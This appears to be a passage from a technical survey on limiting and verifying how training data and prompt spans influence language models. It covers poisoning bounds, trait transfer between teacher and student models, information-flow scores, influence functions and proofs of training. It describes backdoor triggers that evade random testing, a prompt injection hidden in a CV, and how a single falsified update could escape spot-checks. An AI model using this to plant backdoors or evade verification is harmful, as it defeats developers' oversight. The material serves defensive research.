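Whether a bound helps depends on how much data the supplier provides. Suppose clean training produces the behaviour one time in a million, and the developer wants to ensure that poisoning can't raise that above 1%. A supplier of 1% of VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens controls about 127 million sequences. To cover that many, ε would have to be about 0.00000007, which would require so much noise that the model would learn nothing.

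The developer could instead treat all of a supplier's data as one unit. An ε of 9.2 is then enough, which is undemanding by privacy standards. But the program would have to clip the supplier's combined contribution at each step, so a supplier of 1% of the corpus could have no more influence on a step than a supplier of one page.

Voting involves a similar trade-off, because each model learns from only one supplier's data. A dishonest supplier then controls only one vote and can't change an answer that leads by at least three votes, such as four to one among five suppliers. This is practical today for fine-tuning. The guarantee fails if suppliers copy from one another or if all the models start from the same poisoned base.

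With these bounds, a developer can limit what a supplier of fine-tuning data could do to a model, but not yet what a large supplier of pretraining text could do. Requiring suppliers to sign their data doesn't solve this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not that it is safe.

### A student did not inherit its teacher's trait

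When a teacher model writes the training data for a student model, every example comes from the source under suspicion. The natural comparison is with a student of an otherwise identical teacher that lacks the suspect trait. To guarantee that the trait changes the probability of any student behaviour by at most one percentage point, the developer could show that the Bayes capacity from the teacher's trait to the student's weights is at most 1.01, or 0.014 bits. With 10,000 examples, differential privacy guarantees this only if ε is at most about 0.000002 per example.

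The student would then learn nothing useful either, because the intended lesson is also a pattern that runs through all the examples. Limiting how many bits the teacher can send doesn't help, because one bit may be enough to transmit a trait.

No current bound supports this claim for a student that learned anything useful from the teacher. The developer can start the student from a different base model, which usually prevented the transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, although Madl found a way for traits to transfer anyway. The developer can also train a control student with a clean teacher and compare the two students on a list of traits, but this supports only the claim that the original student didn't acquire those traits.

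### Soft labels for language models

Graded bounds are often more useful than exact, all-or-nothing labels, even though so many of these numbers can't be obtained. All-or-nothing labels soon spread to every output of a language model, and then they no longer help anyone decide what to release.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, in the style of quantitative information flow, that would give the amount of information from each source. For example, if an email carried 6 bits from a web page and 0.02 bits from a confidential contract, a policy could allow it to leave the company. The paper also suggests removing or altering an input and watching what the model does, or tracing the flow through the model's internals.

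*GIF* turns the idea into a formula for prompts. It takes one span of the prompt, such as a document, and represents its words as embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes with. It then considers what would happen if someone added random noise with a small variance τ to those numbers. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the noise and the model's next token. Computing this exactly is impractical, so the method replaces the model with a Gaussian channel that responds to very small changes in the same way. The score is

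½ · ln det(I + τM)

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The matrix M describes how strongly small changes to the span alter the probabilities of the next token.

In one example, an applicant's CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's prompt. In tests on software agents, ranking text by these bit scores was on average better than GPT-5.5 at identifying the text behind a policy violation, at about a ninth of the cost. The tests used only the ranking, so they don't show that a fixed limit in bits would work.

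A computer-checked proof shows that the true information flow is at most the score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. This guarantee covers only tiny perturbations of the span, not replacing it with different text.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10s)), and the text of the span sets s to 1. The model then answers "yes" 99.995% of the time. Here M is a single number, 0.0045, and with τ = 0.01 the score is only about 0.00003 bits, even though the span determines the answer. Different text that set s to −1 would make "no" almost certain.

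Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove that scores of this kind shrink as a model becomes confident. In one output out of five, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability for other tokens. Their tool measures the attention from the output to each input, and learns from labelled examples which inputs the output uses. It then sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of true flows. With that share set at 1%, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. The 1% limit is an average over cases that resemble the calibration data, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who looks for unusual cases.

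A policy based on soft labels would also need to track the total information revealed, because a thousand outputs that each carry 0.02 bits can together reveal 20 bits, more than enough for a four-digit PIN.

Neither tool covers training data, because both treat the weights as fixed. If a model recites a patient's record that it memorised during training, the record gets no label because it was never in the prompt.

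### Influence functions

The nearest counterpart for training data is the influence function. It estimates how the loss on a question would change if one training example counted slightly less:

∇L(question)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

The two gradients describe how the question and the example would each move the weights. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Like GIF, the method extrapolates from a tiny change.

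The one-weight model trained on 3, 5, 8 and 2 settles at 4.5. Extrapolating to the removal of the 8 shifts the weight by (4.5 − 8)/4 = −0.875, to 3.625, whereas retraining without the 8 gives 3.33. With a million examples, the error from removing one would be negligible, but it would no longer be negligible if the developer removed a whole subject. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which neural network training rarely does.

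Sindlinger and colleagues checked the method on facts that their model had lost after filtering. These facts depended on the removed sentences, which a good method should therefore find. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, at most 26% contained both names from the fact for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% for a model trained on other text. The method did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself" it reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

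Different versions of the method may also measure different quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the example and the way training responds to that change. In a simple image classifier for which they could calculate the effects accurately, they found almost no agreement between ranking examples by the effect of one extra training step and ranking them by the effect of re-optimising the model.

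For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Cryptographic checking doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes a protocol that lets a client verify another party's scores by requesting training runs on chosen subsets and repeating some of them. The client learns that no other additive scores would predict much better, but even the best additive scores may predict badly if the effects of examples don't simply add up.

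Influence scores are useful for finding documents to remove in a retraining experiment. A low score is weak evidence that a document had no effect.

### Testing the behaviour directly

Even when the mathematics is correct, a careful test of the model is better evidence than a loose bound with doubtful assumptions. The bounds are often very loose. For example, VaultGemma's guarantee gives little protection to text that appears many times, yet Google's test found no memorised text. Many bounds also rest on assumptions that nobody has checked, such as how many copies of a fact the data contains, or how rarely clean training produces a bad behaviour.

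Tests can also bound how often a model gives bad answers. If n random prompts produce no bad answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand prompts give a limit of 0.3%, and three million give one in a million. But that limit applies only to prompts like those tested. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 is one of 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possibilities, so random prompts will almost certainly miss it.

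Tests therefore work best for claims about ordinary use, and for knowledge or traits that the developer can name. Bounds are worth the effort when an opponent can choose the data or the prompt to avoid the tests. A dishonest data supplier can do this, and voting can already give useful guarantees against one for fine-tuning.

### Proving that training ran as stated

A bound describes a training procedure, so a developer who forgot to add the noise could publish the same ε as one who added it. The weight file alone can't show whether the noise was added, just as it can't prove that data was unused.

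Cryptographic proofs can supply evidence that a training run met the conditions a bound depends on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that an answer came from a particular model, proofs that every training step followed the rules, and proofs of a narrower property of training. A narrower proof might show that the program clipped each gradient and added the declared noise, which a differential privacy claim requires.

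*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a proof of every step can also cover the data. The developer first commits to the list of examples, their sources and the starting weights. In the simplest version, a shared random seed determines the batches, so anyone can check the selection. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the list and that the update was correct. The program then combines these proofs into one short proof for the whole run.

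Proofs of training take a long time to generate. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and VGG-11 is far smaller than a modern language model. They also cite a proof of differentially private training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, that took about 100 hours. Their own protocol is fast because it leaves out training, so it can prove a model's scores but not which data the model learned from.

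*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a weaker kind of proof to gain speed. At every step, the program records a code for the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Consecutive records have to match, and the program reruns a random 1% of the steps to check them. For a language model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier who has the weights and the training data can check what the developer used and left out. A verifier with only the weights can check that given test questions were absent, but can't check the rest of the training data.

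The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge, copy or alter this program, but a determined company might be able to, so the fast version is a weaker basis for trust than a cryptographic proof.

Random checks are also better at catching repeated cheating than a single instance. If the developer falsifies 300 updates, the chance that none of them gets rerun is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, compared with 99% for a single falsified update. In the tests, the system almost always caught attacks that were large enough to matter, but these were spread evenly over the run. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit in a single update, since they would fill less than a thousandth of one VaultGemma batch. Nobody has shown that a backdoor learned in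 one update would survive the rest of training, but a verifier would have to rerun every step to rule out such an attack.
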